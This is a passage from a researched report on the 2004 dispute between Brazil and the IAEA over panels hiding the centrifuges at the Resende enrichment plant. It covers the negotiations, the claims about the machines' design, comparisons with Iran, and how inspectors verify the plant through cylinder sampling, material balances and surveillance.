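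The IAEA's leverage came from Brazil's duty to accept safeguards and from the promise Brazilian diplomats had made in April. The agency does not issue operating licenses, and the last license Resende needed came from Brazil's nuclear energy commission, which Gonçalves headed. Press reports sometimes described the agency as having the power to license the plant. UPI's *Brazil And UN Come To Nuclear Agreement* (2004) said that under international law the plant could not begin work until it passed inspection, and NotiSur wrote of UN permission to start.

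The delay did the IAEA little harm, since nobody can divert uranium from an empty plant, but Brazil had more to lose. In April the science ministry expected trial operation to begin in October, and by November the earliest date had slipped to December. In the meantime Brazil kept paying to ship its uranium to Canada and then to Britain for processing. The savings it expected from Resende were small, so money was probably not the main pressure. But the government had announced industrial enrichment the year before and could not deliver it until the centrifuges ran. At a press conference in October, the foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said Brazil wanted a settlement so that it could put the plant into operation.

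Delay also had some disadvantages for the IAEA. The agency had accepted covered machines at Aramar, ABACC had approved Brazil's plan, and the United States, the most powerful member of the agency's board, was telling reporters that it trusted Brazil. If Brazil had eventually started the plant without a deal, the IAEA would have had to accuse a country that few governments suspected of wanting a bomb.

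### The September offer

Formal talks resumed in Vienna in September. On the 23rd, during an IAEA conference there, Campos discussed the coming inspection with the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei. Brazil also presented a new proposal to the IAEA and ABACC that month.

Under the new proposal, Brazil would lower the panels enough to show the tubes leading into and out of the centrifuges but keep the machines hidden. Campos told the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, as quoted by NotiSur, that this was an alternative to both Brazil's earlier proposal and full visual inspection. According to ABACC, participants at the meeting discussed ways to verify the design of the first cascade without seeing the centrifuges. By September, the IAEA was at least willing to consider an inspection in which its staff would not see the machines, and Brazil had stopped arguing that measuring the uranium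 at each end of the plant was enough.

Neither the Brazilian government nor the IAEA has publicly explained why it moved when it did. Brazil's most likely reason was the approaching start date. Pride may have affected the form of the offer. In August, another cable, the US Embassy in Brasilia's *Brazil*, listed a reluctance to appear to bow to external pressure among Brazil's probable reservations about the Additional Protocol. A compromise that Brazil had drafted with ABACC and proposed itself would have been easier to defend at home than one written in Vienna.

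Brazil's offer to show the pipes restored the part of the view the IAEA most needed. The agency could no longer argue that the panels kept it from checking how the cascades were connected. It could still object that the panels hid the size of the machines, but its checks at other plants did not confirm a machine's capacity either.

### What Washington asked for

American officials made few public demands of Brazil, even though President George W. Bush had proposed on 11 February 2004 that countries without working enrichment plants should not acquire them. Resende was about to become Brazil's first enrichment plant on that scale.

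In April a senior State Department official told Slevin that the administration expected Brazil to establish an enrichment capability and to accept safeguards on it. At the meeting in Brasília, Wolf said that Resende was a matter for Brazil to settle with the IAEA, not the United States. He also said that Washington was pressing the agency to strengthen safeguards everywhere and trusted it to keep sensitive technology confidential. This was in effect a reply to Brazil's main argument, since it implied that Brazil could show inspectors its machines without losing its secrets. Five days later the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, was in Brazil to sign an agreement on hydrogen fuel. Agência Brasil's *US Energy secretary says his visit not connected to nuclear inspection* (2004) quotes him as saying that the United States "is not going to tell Brazil what it should do".

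Roger Noriega, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, said the United States had confidence in Brazil and did not want to turn the matter into a bilateral issue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, was blunter, calling on Brazil to resolve its differences with the agency so that they would not overshadow the 2005 NPT review conference. The United States was supporting a Brazilian diplomat, Sérgio Duarte, to chair the conference.

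Secretary of State Colin Powell went furthest in reassuring Brazil when he visited Brasília on 5 October, two weeks before inspectors were due back at Resende. According to Scoop's transcript, *Powell Remarks With Brazilian FM Celso Amorim* (2004), Powell said the United States had no concerns that Brazil was doing anything with its nuclear program except developing power in a controlled and responsible way. He called the differences with the IAEA resolvable and compared them to problems the agency had dealt with in other countries. When a reporter asked whether a deal might help Iran and North Korea resist inspection, Powell said it would give them no additional bargaining power. On the same trip he told Brazil's TV Globo that Brazil had no interest in a nuclear weapon.

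At the same press conference, Amorim objected to Brazil being treated as a suspect. He compared the IAEA to a tax office, which may examine a suspected citizen's bank records and tap their phone, but only checks the tax returns of a citizen above suspicion. The comparison overlooks the fact that NPT safeguards apply to every member without nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone suspects it.

A week later Wolfsthal and Williams (2004) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, criticized the administration in *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation*. They quoted Powell saying "I view this as a matter between Brazil and the IAEA" and called the position extremely passive. They argued that an administration serious about nonproliferation would have called on Brazil to make its program fully transparent, especially while the IAEA was struggling with Iran.

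The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*, published in late November, says the opposite, that Washington had pressured Brazil to give inspectors full access. The April cable shows some American pressure, since Wolf urged Brazil to hurry and to sign the Additional Protocol, but it contains no demand that Brazil uncover the centrifuges. In it, Guerreiro acknowledged that the pressure over Resende came from the IAEA, not the United States. Since the cable was confidential, the embassy had little reason to play down any American demand. Wolf also met privately with Brazilian officials on 13 and 14 April, and he may have made a firmer request then. In public, at least, Washington gave the agency general support for strong inspections but no help on the panels.

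### The visit of 19 October

On 18 October Gonçalves announced the terms of the next visit. Inspectors would see the pipes and valves, and panels would hide the other components. He said the IAEA had stopped asking for total and unrestricted access, and that he was very optimistic it would accept the arrangement.

Three IAEA inspectors, from the United States, France and South Africa, spent the following day at Resende with officials from ABACC and Brazil's nuclear commission. Brazil kept reporters away. According to the AFP report in Dawn, the inspectors were there to check that the plant matched the blueprints Brazil had sent the agency and to find out whether the agreed restrictions would get in the way of their work. INB, the state company that runs the plant, said the inspectors could see only sample points, connections and pipes, not the frames of the centrifuges.

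The two sides then described the result differently. Gonçalves said the agency now accepted that it did not need unlimited access to obtain reliable guarantees. Fleming answered that the IAEA would not compromise on the technical requirements that allowed it to ensure there was no diversion. NotiSur concluded that the agency had backed down. Gonçalves's and Fleming's statements can both be true if the agency's essential requirement was to check the pipes and measure the uranium. But Fleming had also said that the IAEA needed visual access to the centrifuges, and the agency did retreat on that point.

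The two sides did not sign the written agreement that diplomats had expected around the time of the visit. Three days after the visit, *Science* published *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, which estimated that Resende could make enough uranium-235 for five or six bombs a year. The article assumed that the first cascade performs 20,000 SWU a year and divided that by about 3,500 SWU per bomb. Using the figure of 5,000 SWU per bomb from Goldston and colleagues gives four bombs a year. Both results require the operator to use the machines only for making bomb material. INB called the article speculative, and Brazil said it would complain to the United States government.

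The talks continued anyway. Early in November a Foreign Ministry official, Santiago Mourão, told the American embassy that press reports of preliminary IAEA approval sounded correct, though he knew of no formal reply. The US Embassy in Brasilia's *Brazil and the IAEA* records that he described the October visit as mostly concerned with mundane technical matters and noted that 35 other Brazilian installations were already under safeguards. Duarte also presented the negotiations as normal for a new plant. By then, however, Campos had raised the matter with ElBaradei in Vienna and Amorim had discussed it with ElBaradei by telephone, so it was no longer only a question for technicians.

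### The November visit and two announcements

IAEA inspectors visited again from 16 to 18 November. ABACC took part and reports that they tested and approved a method based on photographs, which let them verify the design of the first cascade without seeing its centrifuges. This settled the question raised at the September meeting. ABACC credits INB, the nuclear commission and the navy's technology center, which designed the centrifuges, with helping to find the solution.

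On 24 November Campos announced that the plant would start up before the end of the year. Brazil said in a statement that the plant now met the safeguards conditions for introducing uranium gas and needed only a security license from the nuclear commission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*. The plant would enrich small amounts for six to eight months while engineers adjusted the equipment.

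The IAEA did not confirm this. Fleming told reporters that the agency was still assessing how to inspect the plant, and a European diplomat close to the IAEA said a deal might be a week away. The Brazilian and IAEA accounts differ because the inspectors had verified the plant's design, but that was only part of what the agency had to approve. Gonçalves was more careful than his minister, calling the agreement on the design the basis for a deal on inspections.

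The next day, ElBaradei told journalists that the agency and Brazil had reached "an agreement in principle" on how to verify Resende, according to the unofficial transcript published by the IAEA (2004). He said the approach would allow credible inspections and meet Brazil's need to protect commercial secrets. He expected the two sides to formalize it within a couple of weeks.

Several points were still open, including how often inspectors would come and how many samples they would take each time, according to Fiori's report for Agência Brasil. MercoPress, a South American news agency, said joint inspections of the safeguards at the plant still had to be completed. When ABACC's commission met in December, its staff reported on the progress of the negotiations.

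### The terms, as far as anyone has published them

Morrison notes that the official terms are confidential, so the known ones come from officials' remarks and from analysts with sources. Inspectors can see the pipes and valves. Morrison cites a report that Brazil agreed to reduce the size of the panels, which fits the September offer. The agency also got extra containment and surveillance measures, such as seals and cameras, at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. Inspectors therefore get more information about the flow of uranium in exchange for less about the machines.

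Squassoni and Fite give the most specific term of the agreement, which they say the two sides "apparently" reached. Brazil could keep the bearings hidden in the first module, which was to hold four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for the later modules. They do not explain the purpose of the redesign. Presumably the new casings would conceal the bearings by themselves, so Brazil could remove the panels. If so, the IAEA accepted the panels as a temporary measure around machines that Brazil had already built, and Brazil agreed to solve the problem at its own expense in the machines it had yet to build. The agency also avoided approving panels for the whole plant, which was supposed to have four modules.

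Accounts differ on how much of a centrifuge an inspector can see in the first module. Squassoni and Fite mention only that the bearings were hidden. AFP reported in October that the frames were hidden, and the Arms Control Association described everything except the pipes and valves as covered. A two-meter panel lowered slightly would still hide most of a casing, so the broader description seems closer to what inspectors saw that autumn. The November agreement may have exposed more.

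Neither side has published the final height of the panels, the number of visits a year, the notice inspectors must give, or any deadline for the new casings. It is also unclear what the agency could do if Brazil built a later module with the old casings.

The November 2004 agreement was less complete than the headlines suggested. ElBaradei had expected a formal text within weeks, but in June 2005 Gonçalves told Braun that Brazil and the IAEA had agreed only on inspections during the testing phase. They had settled that inspectors did not need to look behind the panels, but they were still negotiating the procedures for normal operation. Gonçalves expected to finish those within a month.

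## Why Brazil covered the machines: explanations and later evidence

The November 2004 agreement let Brazil keep at least part of each machine hidden without proving that it had a secret worth hiding. Its officials said they were protecting a new kind of bearing. Others suspected that the design came from abroad, or thought Brazil was mainly resisting rules it considered unfair. Few of the doubters believed it was building a bomb, and Palmer and Milhollin wrote in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* that there was little evidence of that. Squassoni and Fite saw no reason in 2005 to question Brazil's commitment, although a former head of its atomic energy agency had just claimed that the military went on developing a weapon after President Collor ended the program. The government vehemently denied his claim.

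### A rotor that touches nothing

The rotor of an ordinary centrifuge stands on a needle with a tiny ball at its tip, which turns in a cup. Magnets steady the top of the rotor without touching it. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, the Austrian Gernot Zippe introduced this design while he was a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union. The small parts that support the rotor are hard to make. Karl Heinz Schaab, a German technician who helped Iraq with centrifuges in 1989 and 1990, recalls in *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s* (2001) that the needle came up in every discussion. The cup had to be accurate to about two thousandths of a millimeter.

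According to Odair Gonçalves, then head of the nuclear energy commission, Brazil's machine has no needle. He told Braun in 2005 that magnets levitate the rotor at both ends, and that Brazil believed nobody else had achieved this. Fixed magnets cannot do this alone, because a rotor hanging between them can always drift in at least one direction, and once it starts to move, the force carries it further. According to *Magnetic bearings*, a survey of fifty years of work on the subject, Samuel Earnshaw argued in 1842 that magnetic suspension cannot be stable in all three directions unless something actively controls the field.

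The bearing therefore has to keep correcting the rotor's position. Sensors measure how far the rotor has strayed, and a control circuit changes the current in the electromagnets to bring it back. Roberto Sales, a University of São Paulo professor who advised the project, gave this description to Guizzo (2006) for *How Brazil Spun the Atom*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Centrifuge rotors can turn 1,500 times a second, so the corrections have to come very fast. Nothing rubs or wears, so Gonçalves expected lower maintenance costs. But every machine needs its own sensors, electronics and reliable power, and a commercial plant has thousands of machines.

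All of this is inside the casing, so it isn't obvious why Brazil also needed panels. Guizzo reports that the details it wanted to protect apparently included the machines' size, shape and materials, and parts of the control system that are visible from outside. An actively controlled bearing needs wiring through the casing, and the position of the connectors might show an engineer the number and location of the electromagnets, which Brazil treats as classified. According to Guizzo's sources, the machines are nearly two meters tall, about the height of the panels. The principle was no longer secret by June 2005, when Gonçalves was explaining it to a reporter, so the panels can only have protected finer details.

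The new casings that Brazil reportedly promised for later modules fit this explanation fairly well. If they were meant to let inspectors see the machines, Brazil was less worried about showing a machine's size than about what the old casing revealed.

The idea of a levitated rotor was not originally Brazilian. Othon Pinheiro da Silva, who led the navy's program, told Guizzo that he came across it as a student at MIT in the 1970s. A scientist from Oak Ridge, the American enrichment center, mentioned in a talk that his group was experimenting with a centrifuge with an advanced bearing system from NASA. Da Silva later learned that the system was active magnetic levitation. Campos, the science minister, called the technology "100 percent Brazilian", which is too strong for the concept but may be true of the engineering, the harder part.

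Critics also say that Urenco had already tried levitation and given it up. Squassoni and Fite cite some who say Urenco found it inefficient, while centrifuge experts told Guizzo that the rotors became too heavy to suspend. Neither account names anyone at Urenco. If weight was the problem, Urenco and Brazil could both have made the right choice, because Urenco's machines are more than three meters tall and a magnet that cannot hold up a long rotor may hold up a shorter one. But the same limit would make it hard for Brazil to catch up. When Guizzo was writing, navy researchers were trying to lengthen the rotor without redesigning the bearings.

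### What the machines could do

Gonçalves's own claim was about friction and upkeep, but others made much larger claims for the machine. According to an unsigned introduction to an online copy of Guizzo's article, Brazilian scientists said their centrifuges would be 25 times more efficient than facilities in France or the United States. Both countries were then using gaseous diffusion, an older process that pumps the gas through porous barriers and consumes far more electricity than centrifuges do, so any decent centrifuge would have compared well.

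Houston Wood, an engineer at the University of Virginia who had worked on American centrifuges, told Guizzo that output rises in direct proportion to the rotor's length and with the fourth power of its speed. Doubling the length doubles the output, and so does spinning the rotor about 19% faster. A better bearing adds output only if it lets engineers build a longer or faster rotor. Otherwise it saves some power and maintenance.

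Guizzo's anonymous sources, who knew the project, put each Brazilian machine at about 30 SWU a year or a little more. They said it was supercritical, meaning it runs above the speed at which the rotor first resonates. Guizzo gives 3 SWU for the machines Iran reportedly used, 50 to 100 for Urenco's and 300 as the design goal for a new American model. Per meter of rotor, Brazil's figure is about 15 SWU, close to the bottom of Urenco's range. That would be respectable for a small program, though well short of the world's best.

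Shirazi and Persbo of VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, gave a lower figure of 10 SWU a year for recent Brazilian machines in a 2011 article carried by WISE International, an anti-nuclear network. They give no source for it. A hall of 1,000 machines would perform 10,000 SWU a year on their figure and 30,000 on Guizzo's. The difference matters to inspectors as much as to customers, since 20,000 SWU is about four bombs' worth of work. Squassoni and Fite concluded in 2005 that outsiders could not know the plant's real efficiency. Campos nevertheless seemed to be counting on assessments that the machines were better than Russia's. Russia's are under a meter tall, so a Brazilian machine may well do more work than a Russian one. But output per machine is a poor guide to cost, because the Russians build simple machines by the million.

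Whether the design was worth stealing also depends on who might want it. José Dirceu, a former chief of staff to Brazil's president, told Braun that it was "strategic intellectual property". Brazil said it had spent nearly a billion dollars on the machines. Guizzo reports that the navy's centrifuge project had spent about $250 million on equipment and infrastructure by late 2004, and the larger sum may include other parts of the submarine program. According to *Techno-Scientific Sovereignty and Echoes of the Cold War?* (Primo, Barros and García Rodríguez, 2025), Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said that knowledge of centrifuges was already widespread and that there was no market in them that would justify Brazil's concern. He also admitted that he did not know what type Brazil made.

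Primo and colleagues, who sympathize with Brazil, answer that China was interested in the Brazilian process, so Brazil had a potential buyer. But Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil did not plan to export enriched uranium until 2015. On the published figures, Brazil's machine had at most half the output of Urenco's, so Urenco had little to learn from it, and Urenco had reportedly already rejected the bearing. A country still running 3-SWU machines would have had much more to gain. Keeping the design from such a country is a good reason for secrecy, but it is a nonproliferation reason that the IAEA shares.

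### The Schaab affair and the suspicion of copied designs

Palmer and Milhollin suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of the centrifuges, because inspectors who saw them might discover that Brazil had Urenco's design data. They thought it unlikely that Brazil feared for its industrial secrets. They pointed to Schaab, who had worked for MAN, a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. When Brazil arrested him in December 1996, Germany wanted to try him for selling blueprints to Iraq. They wrote that there was evidence he and other experts had helped Brazil too, citing a March 1998 report in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, but did not say what the help was or when he gave it.

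exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, follows Schaab through the courts. He fled to Brazil in July 1996, when he learned that Germany was likely to charge him with treason. He spent 15 months in a Brazilian jail, until the country's Supreme Court ruled in his favor in March 1998. He later went home by choice and pleaded guilty to giving Iraq secret documents. The German charges placed the treason in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Iraq, with no mention of Brazil. Schaab's own account also covers only Iraq. Neither omission clears Brazil, because the court narrowed the case to one set of documents and Schaab had no reason to volunteer another offense.

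The dates suggest that Schaab was not the source of the basic design. Da Silva's group first enriched uranium in September 1982, with a steel rotor that already ran on electromagnetic bearings. Schaab had left MAN only that April, and his specialty was carbon fiber. He would have been more useful later, when the navy switched to carbon-fiber rotors. Da Silva told Guizzo that the program was already testing a carbon-fiber machine when he left it in 1994, two years before Schaab moved to Brazil. If da Silva is right, any help Schaab gave with that change came from abroad, before his move.

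The evidence that Brazil bought equipment from the same circle of Germans is firmer. H+H Metalform, a company that later supplied Iraq's centrifuge program, sold a flow-forming machine to a Brazilian naval commission in early 1984, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Engineers make steel rotors by flow-forming, which stretches metal into thin, precise tubes. ISIS believes the navy's centrifuge program used the machine. Brazilians told Guizzo that their purchases from this group were legal and involved no classified data. He also reports that the navy sometimes hid from suppliers that their products were for enrichment, because the suppliers would have refused to sell.

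This machine tool arrived after the navy's first centrifuge was running, and its delivery does not show that Brazil also received a centrifuge design. Advice could still have come with the tool. By 1989 the men working with H+H included Walter Busse, who had run metal production at MAN and knew how to make every steel part of a centrifuge.

Squassoni and Fite also mention persistent rumors that Brazil had secretly acquired a Urenco design, the G-2, from Germany, or another design from Pakistan. Both rumors involve Urenco designs, because A. Q. Khan took Pakistan's from Urenco. Squassoni and Fite cite no document, component or witness for either rumor. Guizzo reports that every other centrifuge in commercial use ran on metal pins, so Brazil's bearings are a reason to doubt an outright copy. But Brazil could have put its own bearings on a copied rotor.

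The hidden-origin theory also does not easily explain the panels. Even without them, inspectors could have compared only the casings with other designs they knew, which might have raised a suspicion but would hardly have proved it. On the published evidence, Brazil probably had some German help with manufacturing, but it remains unproven that its machines contain Urenco's design.

### Unequal rules

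Brazil's resentment of the nuclear order is well documented and predates its centrifuges. Primo and colleagues trace it to Brazil's exports of monazite, a mineral sand that the United States was buying in the 1940s for its nuclear content. Álvaro Alberto, the founder of the national research council, wanted Brazil to trade such minerals only for nuclear technology, but the government never carried out the policy. Between 1948 and 1951 the United States received 5,860 tons, although the agreement covering the exports had lapsed. Alberto lost his post in 1955, after the head of the president's military staff passed on four secret papers, supposedly from the American embassy, that suggested dismissing him.

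The Brazilians whom Kassenova interviewed described the nuclear order as a small version of a world order they considered unfair and outdated. Their main complaint was the double standard by which countries without nuclear weapons accept new duties while countries with them make little progress toward disarmament. President Bush's February 2004 proposal to keep enrichment from spreading to more countries seemed to confirm this. Squassoni and Fite say that such hastily conceived plans revived Brazil's old criticism. During a debate in May 2004, nuclear experts and American officials asked the Brazilian ambassador Roberto Abdenur about placing enrichment under multinational control. He said Brazil would accept it once every country, including the United States, was under United Nations control.

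Resentment better explains Brazil's tone in 2004 than its use of panels. The navy had already used panels at Aramar for years without a public quarrel, and Bush spoke in the same month that inspectors first encountered the panels at Resende, too late to have prompted them. But once Washington proposed dividing countries into those that could be trusted with enrichment and those that could not, removing the panels would have looked like accepting a place in the second group. Squassoni and Fite also saw an older habit. Before joining the NPT, Brazil and Argentina had both disparaged IAEA inspections as intrusive, at a time when each had military work to hide.

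The commercial explanation for Brazil's panels is the strongest of the three, mainly because it accounts for what the panels covered. It works only if Brazil had some reason to think inspectors might pass on what they saw.

### Whether inspectors leak

The IAEA's safeguards agreements require it to protect commercial secrets, and its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty. A state may keep its most sensitive design documents in the country and have inspectors read them there. It may also object to any inspector the agency proposes, so Brazil could have turned away anyone it thought too close to a competitor.

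ElBaradei defended the agency's record in a Moscow interview quoted by Primo and colleagues: "We inspect uranium enrichment plants in many countries, without revealing any industrial secrets." Shirazi and Persbo wrote in an article carried by WISE International that the safeguards department had regular access to sensitive technologies throughout its history without leaking them. Even Palmer and Milhollin, who wanted tougher inspections, relied on the agency's long history of keeping such secrets.

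The absence of known leaks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because this kind of leak would be hard to detect. The victim would have to recognize its secret inside a rival's machine, which the rival would also be hiding.

People inside the industry committed the known thefts of centrifuge technology, including Khan's and Schaab's. Schaab had held clearance for secret centrifuge information at MAN since 1972 and managed his department's classified files for years. In the autumn of 1989 he sold a set of drawings to Iraqi engineers in Vienna for 100,000 marks. His colleague Bruno Stemmler had supplied the drawings and took a fifth of the money.

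The drawings alone did not get Iraq very far. The German court found that they were not enough to develop and build a centrifuge for weapons-grade uranium. Schaab recalls having to explain everything over and over. In April 1990 he helped assemble a rotor in Baghdad, but the test failed at half the intended speed because the equipment could not hold a vacuum. If Iraq achieved so little with full drawings and a visiting expert, an inspector's view of a closed casing would hardly help a beginner.

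The same trial gives Brazil some support, though. Almost every drawing carried the lowest security marking or none, but the prosecutors persuaded the court that the set as a whole deserved a much higher one. Details visible on a casing could similarly reveal more together than separately to someone who already builds centrifuges. The October 2004 inspection team included an American and a French inspector, and Guizzo notes that both countries were planning centrifuge plants. Brazil's worry about these inspectors was not absurd, although it could have objected to them individually.

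The closest thing to a counter-example in the literature on Resende is a leaked memorandum. Bruno Pellaud wrote it about his negotiations with Euratom, the European inspectorate, when he was the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards. Squassoni and Fite say that European legislators leaked it, rather than an inspector. By their account, it described the agency's difficulties in using new verification technologies at Urenco's plants, not the design of a centrifuge. *Nuclear Fuel* wrote about it in 1997.

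Information about Resende also got out, first through the specialists who described the coverings to the *Washington Post*. People familiar with the project gave Guizzo the most revealing details, the machines' height and output, and asked him not to name them because the work was classified. These sources were more likely Brazilians than inspectors, because panels had blocked the inspectors' view of the machines in 2004. Brazil has nevertheless maintained that it covered the machines to protect secrets, and its officials have since used the same argument against the Additional Protocol.

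### Iran and the question of precedent

The *Washington Post* article of April 2004 warned that Brazil's refusal could set a precedent for other countries, Agência Brasil reported at the time. Palmer and Milhollin argued that if Brazil could deny the IAEA a view of its centrifuges, Iran could demand the same right, because both countries belonged to the NPT, which in their view offered no legal ground for treating them differently. Iran was planning to install thousands of centrifuges at Natanz and, like Brazil, said they were only for reactor fuel. Palmer and Milhollin also warned that a screen might conceal a connection to a hidden supply of uranium. Wolfsthal and Williams accepted that few people thought Brazil wanted a weapon, but considered the two cases too closely related to ignore what one implied for the other.

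Brazil rejected comparisons with Iran by pointing to its own conduct. In October 2004 the ambassador José Maurício Bustani repeated the Foreign Ministry's objection in a letter to the London *Times*. Gonçalves told Braun the following year that the parallel "does not exist". He said Brazil had never given any sign of irregularity, while inspectors in Iran had found undeclared, highly enriched uranium. Squassoni and Fite point out that Brazil had admitted some 15 years earlier to secret activities of its own. But Brazil was not then a member of the NPT, so it had not violated the treaty.

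Palmer and Milhollin were right that the treaty puts both countries under the same obligations, but that does not mean the IAEA has to accept the same evidence from both. When inspectors have found undeclared material in a country, they have a specific reason to ask for more access there. Brazil's reply is weak because it concerns the past. The panels and pipes stay in place when governments change, so an arrangement that depends on a country's good record gives the least assurance when the country is about to break its obligations.

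Precedents influence these negotiations, as Brazil's use of Aramar showed. The IAEA seems to have limited Resende's value as a precedent, because the terms there are confidential and reportedly allow the covers only in the first module, which would make them harder for another state to cite.

Shirazi and Persbo write that Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, so at the time of the Resende dispute it was giving inspectors more access than Brazil was. Iran stopped after the IAEA's board voted to report it to the UN Security Council. In 2007 it also went back to an older rule that required it to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrives.

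In 2011 an Iranian opposition group announced that a factory near Tehran was making centrifuge parts. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, replied that Iran had no duty to tell the agency about it, and that its obligations required only the inspection of centrifuge machines. He was defending the secrecy of the workshops, which the IAEA did not routinely inspect in Brazil either. But he accepted inspection of the machines themselves, which Brazil had refused.

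A broader precedent may have mattered more. American officials had defended Brazil's enrichment plant by pointing to its democracy and its nonproliferation record. In July 2005 the Bush administration used the same two criteria to justify nuclear cooperation with India, which had never joined the NPT. Squassoni and Fite feared that such exceptions would open loopholes for Iran and North Korea. Brazil's position also shifted. It had objected to any comparison with Iran, but by 2010 it was working with Turkey to broker a deal over Iran's nuclear fuel. Kassenova records that Iran signed their joint declaration before the plan fell through.

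Soltanieh's remark is one official's public statement and does not show what Iran asked for in private. It is still unclear whether Iran or any other state has ever cited Resende to get its own machines covered.

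## Checking the plant with the machines covered, 2004 to 2026

INB began feeding uranium gas into the first cascade at Resende in February 2005, for tests that Squassoni and Fite expected to take six months. The government inaugurated the plant on 5 May 2006. Four days later an IAEA spokesman, Marc Vidricaire, said the safeguards the agency had agreed with Brazil would meet its requirements, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN to monitor Brazil uranium-enrichment plant* (2006). He did not confirm that Brazil had started enriching uranium.

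Nobody has published the full inspection procedure. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, note only that the IAEA's approach in Brazil differs from the Hexapartite one it uses at Urenco's plants. But ABACC's equipment lists and annual reports show much of the procedure, and inspectors' work elsewhere is a fairly close guide to the rest. Inspectors have to catch an operator who removes declared uranium, makes extra product from undeclared feed, or enriches beyond the declared level. The panels affect some of these three tasks much more than others.

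### Cylinders, scales and the yearly balance

Inspectors can check for missing uranium at Resende about as well as at any other plant, because they do most of this work outside the cascade hall. To find how much uranium a steel cylinder holds, they weigh it, subtract its empty weight and multiply by 0.676, the share of uranium by weight in uranium hexafluoride. A radiation detector held against the cylinder gives a quick, rough estimate of the enrichment, with random errors that Boyer and colleagues put at about 4% for enriched product, 10% for natural feed and 20% for tails. Laboratory analysis of a sample is accurate to within about 0.5%, even for tails. Inspectors therefore use the detector on many cylinders and take samples from a few.

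The number they check depends on how many cylinders a thief would have to open. Suppose a plant fills N cylinders a year with x kilograms of uranium-235 in each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of M kilograms. The operator must empty at least m = M/x cylinders, rounded up. To have a probability of 1 − β of picking at least one of them, inspectors check about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/m))

*Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck et al., 2010) applies this to a model plant of 500,000 SWU a year. The plant fills 53 product cylinders, each with about 69 kilograms of uranium-235. Taking 75 kilograms means opening at least two, so inspectors who check 16 have an even chance of finding one that was opened. That is the target for countries that, like Brazil, have no Additional Protocol, while 20% may be enough for countries with one.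 Resende's 2023 output would fill about four such cylinders, so inspectors can measure them all.

Once a year they also draw up the material balance:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for, PB the stock at the beginning of the period, X the uranium that came in, Y the uranium that left and PE the stock at the end. An operator who has taken uranium can keep accurate records and hope the missing amount passes for measurement error. If the operator falsifies the records to hide the loss, they no longer match the inspectors' measurements. The IAEA therefore also adds up the differences between the operator's records and its own measurements, and considers that total together with MUF.

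Measurement error grows with the amount of uranium a plant handles. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.2% of throughput, which is 13 kilograms of uranium-235 at the 500,000-SWU model plant. At 3 million SWU it is 76 kilograms, as much as the agency is trying to detect. The agency treats a gap of three standard deviations as a sign of diversion. Resende today is about a tenth the size of the model plant, so its standard deviation should be a little over one kilogram and the threshold about four.

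This weakens the worry in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* that the unexplained amount at Resende could be considerable. Even at the 200,000 SWU a year that Palmer and Milhollin foresaw for 2014, an unexplained amount of about 16 kilograms would trigger the alarm if the plant measured to the usual standard.

The panels hide the uranium inside the centrifuges, and inspectors cannot weigh it. But each machine holds only about ten grams, so even 5,000 of them would contain about 50 kilograms of uranium, including less than two kilograms of uranium-235. More uranium sticks to the inner surfaces, and inspectors probably depend on the operator's estimate of that amount.

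### Cameras, pipes and dust

The balance covers only recorded uranium. To detect unrecorded uranium, inspectors watch the stations where workers connect cylinders to the plant. The 2004 agreement gave the IAEA extra surveillance there, and in 2010 Peixoto, of ABACC, listed a digital multi-camera system at the "commercial" enrichment plant, meaning Resende. Seals on valves and cylinders show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. ABACC inspectors collect metal seals at headquarters before each mission and bring back the unused ones and any they have removed.

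A camera at the feed station would record an unreported cylinder. It would also record workers connecting a cylinder of finished product to the feed line, which an operator could do to enrich reactor-grade uranium further. The panels don't weaken this check, except that a camera at the station can't see a second connection inside the hall.

ABACC and the IAEA have equipment that reports remotely whether their monitoring devices are working. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* says they had installed it at three Argentine power reactors and at Angra 2, and mentions no installation at an enrichment plant. Inspectors may therefore not learn that a camera at Resende is broken until their next visit.

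To check for enrichment above the declared level, inspectors measure gamma rays from the gas in the pipes. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector on a pipe can estimate how much of it is in the gas. The steel absorbs some of the rays, and inspectors correct for this by measuring the pipe wall's thickness with an ultrasonic gauge. Uranium stuck to the inside of the pipe also radiates and can mask the signal from the thin gas, which is one reason the test shows only whether enrichment is above 20%.

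Brazil also allows a more exact check. Inspectors at its centrifuge plants take gas samples from process lines as well as cylinders, on both routine and unannounced visits, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Operators elsewhere seldom allow sampling from the cascades. It is unclear whether the Brazilian sampling lines are inside the hall, but Brazzil reported that in October 2004 INB listed "sample points" among the things the visitors could see there. If the lines are in the hall, inspectors get a better measurement at the covered plant than at many uncovered ones.

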